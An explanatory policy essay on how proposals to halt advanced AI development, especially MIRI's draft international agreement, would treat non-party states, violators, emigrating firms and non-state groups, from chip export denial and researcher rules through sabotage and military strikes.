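# How plans to halt AI development deal with states and actors that refuse to take part

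## What a halt plan is and why non-participants matter

A halt plan is a published proposal to stop or cap the development of the most capable AI systems by treaty or national law. Most plans aim to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built ASI. Supporters of a halt think nobody yet knows how to build it safely, and they want governments to hold back development until somebody does.

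No major AI power has agreed to a halt, and a common reason for refusing is that others would carry on. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed US legislation to slow the most advanced AI work but called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes the first of his reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His worry is about holdouts, meaning states, companies or groups that refuse to take part in a halt. Much milder proposals have holdouts too. In autumn 2026 twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, and the Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* pointed out that the United States, China and India had not signed.

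### What a halt restricts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published the full text of a model treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict large training runs, the chips used for them, and some of the research behind them.

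A training run is the process in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Its size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and MIRI's draft forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside, and software is easy to copy and hide, so MIRI's *Summary* of the draft focuses mainly on hardware. States would gather their larger groups of AI chips into monitored sites and track new chips as they leave the factory.

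Scher and colleagues like the restriction on research least, calling such bans "normally a bad idea", but they defend this one because better algorithms would weaken a cap on training size. Past trends suggest that such improvements cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability to a third each year. After five more years, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 243, and the cap would permit models far more capable than the ones it was meant to stop. A single invention can also bring faster progress than the trend predicts. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal.

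### Why one holdout may be enough

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt "must extend to all countries" because ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. MIRI adds that a partial halt changes who is in front, because cautious developers stop while reckless ones keep going.

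Those intervals are rough. Scher and colleagues estimated them in late 2025 by comparing existing models, and they say nobody knows how far the current frontier is from ASI. The danger is also disputed. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will see a holdout as an ordinary competitor, but the prospect of losing a lead to a competitor can be enough to keep a state out of a halt.

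A simple game illustrates the problem. Two states, A and B, each choose to halt or to build ASI. A state that builds alone gains a lead worth 10, and the other state loses 10. If both build, neither gets a lead. If at least one builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. These numbers are illustrative. A's expected payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B halts | B builds |
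|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −10 − 100p, 10 − 100p |
| A builds | 10 − 100p, −10 − 100p | −100p, −100p |

Suppose both governments put p at 2%. If B halts, A gets 8 by building and 0 by halting. If B builds, A gets −2 by building and −12 by halting. Building is better for A whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both build and get −2, when both could have had 0 by halting. This is the free-rider problem, in which each state wants the other to halt while it keeps building.

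Now suppose both A and B put p at 30%. If B halts, building gives A −20, so A does better to halt too. If B builds, A still does better to build, since building gives it −30 and halting gives it −40. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do, and a halt can hold as long as each trusts the other to keep it. This change happens when p passes 10%, which is the value of the lead divided by the loss from the catastrophe. For a government that counted extinction as a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 1%.

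The hard case is when only one side thinks the risk is high. If A puts it at 30% and B at 2%, B builds whatever A does, and A foresees this and builds too. Scher and colleagues cite a real example among companies, that of Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go on without him. The halting side can try to persuade B that the danger is greater, or it can change B's payoffs. As long as A halts, a penalty worth more than 8 makes halting the better choice for B, and so does a reward of the same size for joining. A reliable threat to wreck B's project removes the 10 that B would gain from building.

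The table is based on the assumption that the danger is the same however many states build. If a second project adds as much danger as the first, two builders face −200p each, and a government that puts p at 30% does better to halt, even alone (−40 against −60). People who favour a unilateral halt and people who think it pointless may disagree mainly about how much danger a second project adds.

### Five kinds of non-participant

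A non-party state has never signed the treaty. Because a treaty binds only its parties, the state breaks no promise by building ASI, and inspectors have no right to enter. Halting states mostly control their own dealings with it, meaning what they sell, what they buy and whom they admit. MIRI notes that even a harmless non-party is a burden because somebody has to pay to monitor it, and that cost weighs most on small countries that join early.

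The secret violator has signed and cheats, so the difficulty is detection. Here the plans rely on inspections, intelligence services and protection for whistleblowers. Suspicion can do damage even where nobody is cheating: Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China. MIRI's nuclear parallel is Iran, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. MIRI says that Iran is seeking weapons, which Iran denies. (A party that breaks the halt in the open poses no problem of detection, and the others would have to deal with it much as they would with a non-party that builds.)

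The precedent for withdrawal is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and came under severe sanctions. A state that leaves an AI halt could be more dangerous than one that never joined, because MIRI expects the members to hold most of the world's AI hardware. Its draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help to dismantle its own capacity to build ASI. This rule is least likely to work on a government that leaves in order to race, since it would have little reason to spend its last year taking its chip clusters apart.

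Companies and researchers can also move abroad while their home government observes the halt. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, so a few emigrants could greatly help a small programme. MIRI's plan would require each party to forbid its citizens and firms to assist banned research anywhere in the world, and would fund safer jobs for former AI developers. Computing power is easier to move abroad than people are. Chinese companies already use US-made chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a JPMorgan report covered in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. A Taiwanese news report of December 2026, udn's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, describes new US rules that require data centres to declare who rents their computing power.

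A non-state group, such as a criminal or extremist organisation, has no treaty seat and no national trade to threaten, so governments must rely on police and intelligence work. Its main obstacle now is scale. MIRI argues that such a group could not finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time without large numbers of chips. Continued progress in algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed every year, which is another reason MIRI wants to restrict research.

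### The chip supply chain

Each of these cases is easier to handle if the non-participant has no chips, and few companies can make them.

US companies lead in chip design, the first stage of AI chip production. NVIDIA accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. NVIDIA's share is falling. The research firm DIGITIMES expects it to ship only 33.1% of AI accelerators in 2027, udn reports, though that figure counts chips, not computing power. The shift matters less for a halt plan than for an investor, because the rivals that are gaining, Google, Amazon and AMD, are also American and fall under the same export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it.

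Most chip designers then send their plans to a factory owned by TSMC in Taiwan. According to MIRI, TSMC makes nearly all AI processors on its 4- to 6-nanometre processes, where a smaller number denotes a more advanced generation. Production has since moved to newer processes. DIGITIMES forecasts that in 2027, 75.4% of high-end AI accelerators will come from TSMC's 3-nanometre process and another 10.4% from its 2- and 4-nanometre processes, as udn's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU* reports. Nearly all the rest, 14.1%, would come from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that supplies Huawei and other Chinese designers.

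The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC depends on these machines to make its advanced chips.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. Three companies sell it, two South Korean (SK Hynix and Samsung) and one American (Micron). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). Their shares can change quickly, and SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, but no fourth company has entered the market. The most likely entrant is China's CXMT, whose share of the wider memory market rose from 4% to 10% over the same year.

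MIRI concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The conclusion is weaker if China stays out, because China has its own supply chain, though it is still small. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

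Who already owns chips matters as well as who can make them. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. If the United States refused to take part, denying it new chips would leave its companies' existing stock in place.

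A cut-off would soon leave most other countries with a tiny share of the world's computing power, because the amount sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Scher and colleagues warn against taking comfort from a small share, however. They focus on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a cluster big enough to train a dangerous model stays big enough however many chips other countries add.

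### The measures, from mildest to most severe

Halt plans and their critics discuss six kinds of measure against a state that stays out or breaks its word.

1. Exclusion from benefits. Members share computing clusters, technical help and the costs of monitoring among themselves, and outsiders go without.
2. Export denial. Members refuse to sell outsiders AI chips, the machines that make them, or the materials and parts that go into them.
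3. Import bans. Members refuse to buy AI services from outside, so that a foreign firm that skips the costs of safety cannot undercut their own.
4. Sanctions. Members restrict trade well beyond AI, freeze assets and deny visas.
5. Sabotage. States disrupt a project by covert or cyber means. MIRI places the seizure or disabling of hardware just above cyber operations.
6. Force. States attack a project openly, for example with a kinetic strike, meaning a physical attack such as an air strike on a data centre.

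The measures are listed by severity, which only partly matches the order in which they would be used. Export denial has to start early because it does not affect chips that a state already holds, so MIRI would apply it to every non-party from the outset, including those with no wish to build ASI. Some measures also don't work against some targets. For example, an import ban does not affect a secret military project with nothing to sell. The largest escalation on the list is from sanctions to sabotage, because states go from withholding their own goods and money to damaging property on someone else's territory.

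### The plans

Five published halt plans differ in how far along this list they go. Three aim at broad international agreement: MIRI's draft, the treaty proposals of the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A fourth would have middle powers jointly press the United States and China. Middle powers are states with substantial economic or technological weight, such as Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The fifth, a US bill co-sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, works through national law.

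*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, belongs beside them although it does not propose a halt treaty. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rival powers deter each other from trying to build ASI because each can sabotage the other's project. It is the only one of the six proposals designed for a world in which Washington and Beijing both stay outside any halt. It is also relevant to MIRI's plan, which would ultimately permit sabotage too, because a threat of sabotage deters only a government that believes it.

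## MIRI's draft agreement: denying outsiders chips, tools and expertise

Under MIRI's plan, members would begin by denying outsiders what an ASI project needs: AI chips, the machines that make them, and people who know how to train large models. They would turn to sabotage last.

Scher and three colleagues at the institute published the draft in November 2025. Alongside its fifteen articles, they explain their choices and list earlier treaties with similar provisions. They describe the numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

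The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by unanimous agreement. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the technical limits. Other states would join later, and a few might negotiate seats on the council.

### Limits that bind only members

Members could train models freely with up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They could not train above 10^24, except for some narrow uses. Models that already exist when the agreement takes effect could use at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues set the main cap below the size of some earlier runs to allow for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state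 of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Members would also have to declare every covered chip cluster, meaning any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and keep it at a site open to inspectors. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cluster limit supports the training cap, because someone who avoids monitoring by staying at 16 H100s needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

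These limits do not apply to outsiders. By the same arithmetic, a state with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and a state with 10,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in just under four months. The draft does not oblige members to stop such a state. Article I only requires them to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members against ASI development in non-party states. Members do, however, control the supply of chips.

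### Chips and the machines that make them

Under Article VI, members could sell AI chips and chip-making equipment only with authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body. The rules would depend on the goods and the buyer.

| | Sale to a member | Sale to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Normally refused |
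| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter than those for chips because the equipment lasts longer. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, which limits the harm from a sale to the wrong buyer, while chip-making equipment could supply a state for many years. They are particularly worried about a state that joins, builds a chip industry with other members' equipment and then leaves. Before approving a sale, the council would therefore assess the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw. Since the council needs unanimity, either the United States or China could block a sale to another member. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that nobody can stockpile them for a rapid attempt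 to build ASI.

In the last row of the table, "advanced" means any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes smartphone processors. The draft has no presumption for or against the sales in that row, so a strict Technical Body could badly damage an outsider's electronics industry, including in a country with no interest in ASI.

Governments have imposed embargoes like this before. During the Cold War, Western states used a joint committee, CoCom, to keep munitions, nuclear materials and some industrial goods, including semiconductors, from the communist bloc. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts the export of nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues take such precedents to show that governments can set up a measure of this kind, but do not claim they show it would work against ASI.

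Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty led by China. MIRI would copy the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Under an AI version, Taiwan would in practice be a member without formally joining. Because it would still be a non-party, Article VI, read literally, would stop ASML from selling its machines to TSMC, so the arrangement would need an exemption.

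### What outsiders could still rent and sell

An outsider that cannot buy chips could still rent them. Article VI does not prevent a company in a non-party state from using a member's data centre over the internet, because inspectors there would check that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues note that, if necessary, members could ban this kind of rental or cut outsiders off from finished AI models offered online. Either step would make staying out less attractive, but it would also give outsiders a stronger reason to build their own chips and data centres, which inspectors could not monitor.

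In a November 2025 post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes two more measures. One is a ban on importing their AI services. Without it, firms in member countries that lose business to cheaper foreign rivals would have a reason to lobby their governments against joining. The ban protects those firms' sales at home but not in third countries. The other is to restrict the inputs and raw materials that outsiders need for their AI supply chain. MIRI does not list the materials.

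Measures like these work best on a state that trades heavily with the members. MIRI thinks this describes most countries with many advanced chips, because they depend on the United States, China or both.

### Whether outsiders' chips run down

MIRI expects the stock of chips that outsiders already own to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. But on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so outsiders could still reach greater capabilities if their computing power shrinks more slowly than that.

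The table assumes that an outsider gets no new chips and loses a fixed share of its stock every year, while algorithms keep improving at the threefold rate. The shares are illustrative. The last column shows how much training the remaining chips can do, adjusted for better algorithms.

| Chips lost each year | Chips left after five years | Effective training capacity after five years |
|---|---|---|
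| 20% | 33% | 80 times the original |
| 50% | 3% | 7.6 times the original |
| 67% | 0.4% | Same as the original |

A useful life of a few years suggests a loss somewhere between the first two rows. The outsider would therefore become more dangerous even as its hardware failed, and the danger would stay constant only if it lost two-thirds of its chips every year. The change is even greater for small clusters. After five years, 16 working H100s could train a model in three days that would have taken them two years at the start.

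An outsider's chips may also become obsolete more slowly than MIRI expects. Chips become obsolete when better ones appear, and Article VIII would restrict research on better AI chips throughout the coalition. Old chips would then lose value mainly by breaking, and smuggled chips could replace some of the broken ones. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

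The weak point in this calculation is the threefold rate, a historical average from a period when many companies and universities worked on algorithms at once and often published their findings. In a halt, members would stop most of that work, and an isolated state would have to find its own improvements with few chips for experiments. MIRI admits that such a state could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power but thinks this would take many years.

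Nobody knows how fast such a state could improve efficiency, but it wouldn't have to match the historical trend, in which efficiency triples each year (a 200% gain). If its stock of chips halved every two years, a gain of about 41% a year would keep its capacity level.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a later analysis from the same team that MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that some kinds of progress are much faster. It concerns catch-up progress, roughly the yearly drop in the compute needed to reach a level that others have already reached. At 60 times a year, if 16 H100s took two years to train a model, then one year later they could train an equally capable one in 12 days. The figure is probably a poor guide to how fast an outsider could move beyond the point where the leaders stopped, since there would be nobody ahead to learn from. But a state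 that was behind when the halt began might reach that point quickly.

The Technical Body could respond by lowering the limits on training and cluster size, and in an emergency its head could lower them immediately for thirty days. The lower limits would still bind only members. How long it helps to deny outsiders chips therefore depends mostly on how slowly research advances outside the coalition, which is why the draft also has rules about people.

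### Rules that follow people and firms

Article VIII divides restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research. Member countries would agree not to assist banned research abroad, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, or providing chips or tools. Scher and colleagues made the list this broad to cover cases where a company in one country hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each country would be responsible for stopping its part.

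A firm could not escape the halt by moving its laboratory to a non-party state. Its home government would still have to punish it, and its backers in other member states would also be breaking the law. Article IX leaves the penalties to each government but requires them to be severe enough to deter violations. The authors cite as a model the fines and prison terms for leaking nuclear secrets in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build ASI.

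MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest for dangerous work even if they move to a non-party state. The agreement would not require the host government to hand them over, so the threat would mostly affect people who hope to travel or go home. MIRI would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from visiting such states, as the US government already does with employees of some research offices.

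Tracking people with AI expertise would be harder the more of them governments tried to include. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical to frontier work. Governments could interview people in a group of that size and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse a system for tracking researchers, but they think an ASI controlled by perhaps one to ten people is the greater danger to freedom.

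Under Article X of the draft, members would also give asylum and safe-travel documents to people who report dangerous work, and to their families. This covers reports of any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, as well as breaches of the agreement, so an engineer who reported a non-party's ASI project they worked on would qualify. Such reports would be valuable because the coalition's inspectors have no right to enter a non-party state, and members are encouraged but not obliged to spy on one. A 1992 US law similarly offered up to 750 visas to scientists from former Soviet and Baltic states who had worked on weapons and other high technology. Scher and colleagues also considered cash rewards, but they expect some people to see these as payment for betraying one's country.

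MIRI would fund safer jobs for former AI developers, which would also force a rogue state to offer more money to recruit them. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What members get

The coalition would let members use its shared computing clusters for socially beneficial AI. Richer members would also give poorer countries technical help and pay part of their monitoring costs. The Executive Council's members, initially only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. This should ease small countries' worries about cost, although they would still have to pay for their own domestic enforcement.

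For most governments, the larger benefit of joining would be the right to own and make AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe this as a positive incentive, because members could have chips under supervision without other states acting against them. But most countries can already buy AI chips, so the agreement would take away something they have and return it only if they join. This can still be an effective incentive, since outsiders would be worse off, but governments may well resent it.

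Joining would also mean accepting the authority of the United States and China. Either country's inspector could refuse permission for a mid-sized training run in a third country. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, while other members can only make recommendations, so a country like India would be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing could change without its consent. The authors expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies and armies, to join only if it suits their interests. They leave open who else would get a seat on the agreement's council.

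### Leaving the agreement

Article XV allows a member to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During the 12-month notice period, it must either send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into custody that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still use force against it under Article XII if there is credible evidence that it is working towards ASI.

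The notice period is ordinary, since the Outer Space Treaty requires a year and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up the equipment goes further than anything they can readily find in past treaties. They think it is necessary because if one state left to race for ASI, others could follow, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

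The United States or China could make this duty very hard to apply, because the council would have to approve custody of the chips unanimously and the draft has no rule removing a departing member's vote.

The paper lists several stronger safeguards that are not in the draft agreement. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently shut them down. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These options don't depend on the cooperation of a government that wants to leave. The technical ones would take time, since Scher and colleagues think secure controls on the chips themselves are probably two to five years away.

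MIRI also considered scrapping all existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. MIRI decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

### Whether a great power would sign

The obvious objection is that no great power would agree to this. It would have to stop its companies' most advanced work and admit a rival's inspectors to its data centres, and it could leave the agreement only by surrendering its chips. If China proposed the agreement, American politicians could easily conclude that Beijing wanted to slow them down. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused even though it had no bomb. Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to end the American lead in AI, risk leaks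 of sensitive information, and cost industry and financial markets money. They also say that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept it.

MIRI says it wrote the draft for a time when leaders have become alarmed. It argues that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, for example after a near miss or a surge of public support for regulation. It imagines governments adopting the terms gradually. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could check. Other countries would join after that, and the members would try to persuade the holdouts.

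MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues that a misaligned ASI, one whose goals conflict with human survival, would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that believes this has much less to gain from cheating on the agreement than from secretly building a nuclear weapon.

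This is a reasonable account of why two frightened governments might sign. In the two-state game described earlier, it matches the case where both put the risk above the threshold and trust each other to halt. It does not explain why both would sign if only one were frightened, and the draft's inducements would do little to persuade the other. Access to chips is a strong offer to a country that has to import them. It is a weaker offer to China, which makes some of its own, and weakest for the United States, whose companies would keep the chips they already have.

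## MIRI's draft agreement: sabotage and military force as a last resort

### Yudkowsky's call for air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea of enforcing a halt by military force to a wide public in March 2023 with his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The essay responded to an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading language model. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and he wanted governments to track every sale of GPUs, the chips that AI developers use.

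If intelligence showed that a country outside the ban was building a GPU cluster, he wanted participating countries to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

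Press coverage concentrated on these passages, and the essay prompted a question at a White House press briefing. Vice objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his measures could cause. Futurism summed up his position as "hell to pay" for anyone who violated the ban, though the sentence about air strikes concerned a country outside the agreement, which would have broken no promise. Some readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears noticed this and thought he was asking for much more than an enforceable treaty. Another thought he should have called for a law without describing how it would be enforced.

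Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had never proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that governments should be ready to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The nuclear risk in his essay was the risk of retaliation, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He accepted that most agreements bind only their signatories, and he called an alliance that declares its intention to strike an outsider "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He argued that a ban could never work if every country had to join voluntarily, but that a few determined powers might enforce one even if Russia refused.

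Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He condemns such attacks and says they could not work, because other companies would buy the chips and carry on. By the same reasoning, destroying one data centre in an air strike achieves little unless a ban already holds almost everywhere else, and he presents the strike as a way to protect such a ban.

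His example is North Korea, which he says may have around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the United States and China say that they were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, which would end badly for its leaders, but he would not spare the data centre for fear of one.

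Whether this is reasonable depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Suppose a government thinks that nuclear retaliation would be a tenth as bad as extinction, and that a strike would remove the danger from a data centre. If it puts the chance that the data centre would cause extinction at 1%, it should strike only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If it puts the chance of extinction above 10%, it should strike even if retaliation is certain. These numbers are illustrative, and a strike that only delayed the project would justify much less risk.

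### What Article XII permits

Article XII of MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would let members take "Protective Actions", a term that covers sabotage, seizure and military force against an ASI project. The article invokes the right of self-defence and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require members to act early.

A member could act against any state or other actor inside or outside the agreement, including a state that has withdrawn. "Other actor" would cover companies and criminal groups, and the draft does not require the consent of the country where a company keeps its chips. The member would need "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or is about to start, activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI. The draft does not define credible evidence, and each member would judge its own evidence.

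A presumption in Article II makes this test easier to meet than it looks. The draft defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it would be very hard to prove that a particular project was heading there. Members therefore assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation from the Technical Body is aiming for ASI. This would apply to a non-party that repeated the DeepSeek-V3 run, which was about three times the limit, although that model is obviously not an ASI. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Any action must still be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out an air strike on a harmless project, but the project's owner would start out presumed to be pursuing ASI.

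Article XII also refers, oddly, to non-parties that act "in violation of" the articles on training, chips and research, though none of these articles binds them. The phrase presumably means conduct that would be a violation if they were members.

Members would normally have to try other measures first, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would not need the Council's approval to act. The draft sets no minimum time for these steps, and members could skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

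That exception could apply in many important cases. A project with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, while sanctions usually take months or years to have much effect. The agreement's procedure for suspected cheating would also take longer than the run, since it gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues made these deadlines short, hoping that members would wait for a ruling before using force. But a model trained at the limit is probably a long way from ASI, so a government that failed to stop one run would often still have time for diplomacy.

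Protective Actions may include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the interception or seizure of chip clusters, military action against AI hardware, and the physical disabling of facilities that directly support an ASI project. The list is open-ended but names only equipment and facilities, not researchers. Members must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, because they forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires. The difference could matter because Article II counts power supplies and cooling equipment as AI hardware, and a data centre may share its electricity and water with a city.

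The draft forbids members from using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. It prohibits annexation and permanent occupation, but does not rule out troops holding a site temporarily.

The state that acts must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies its targets and commits it to stop under stated conditions, but it can wait until "security permits". This requirement suits an air strike better than covert sabotage. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent, but a state running a similar operation would have a security reason to delay the statement for years.

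An action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped. It must also end if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips and other relevant assets, or if the acting state decides that the threat has abated.

Members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. Read literally, this applies even to a member whose data centre has been destroyed. Non-parties make no such promise, so the agreement would give a holdout and its allies outside the coalition no reason to treat a strike differently from any other attack. An ally inside the coalition would have to choose between its defence pact with the holdout and Article XII.

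### Who judges a strike

A single member could therefore act on its own evidence, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. If the Council found the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the offender. The draft does not provide compensation for the victim. Members can formally complain about misuse of Protective Actions, but non-parties cannot.

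Article III makes this review much weaker for the United States and China, the Council's two initial members, because both must agree to any decision. The draft does not require a member to stand aside when the Council reviews that member's own conduct. If the United States destroyed a data centre in a non-party state, the Council could not condemn the strike unless the United States agreed, and the same would be true for China. The United States and China could, however, act together to punish any other member that carried out a strike.

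The state that struck could also influence when the action ends. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States, if it had struck, could probably block a certificate that the threat had gone and use its own judgement about when to stop. The promise not to retaliate is also open to interpretation, since it covers only measured actions. If China struck an American partner outside the coalition and claimed that the strike was measured, no neutral body could rule on the claim, and the United States would have to decide for itself whether its promise still applied.

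The problem is worse if the United States or China suspects the other of cheating. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites, also need consensus, so the accused government could block an inspection of its own site. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The accuser could still use its intelligence services, its sanctions and, under Article XII, force. Scher and colleagues provide for independent American and Chinese verification, which might settle some of these disputes. But because either government could veto the Council's peaceful remedies, each would have fewer alternatives to force against the other.

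*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids much of this. Its Article XII is almost word for word the same, but its Council is very different.

| | Version published with the book, September 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
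| Finding that a strike was unjustified | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Who receives the review | The Council and a conference of all parties | The Council |
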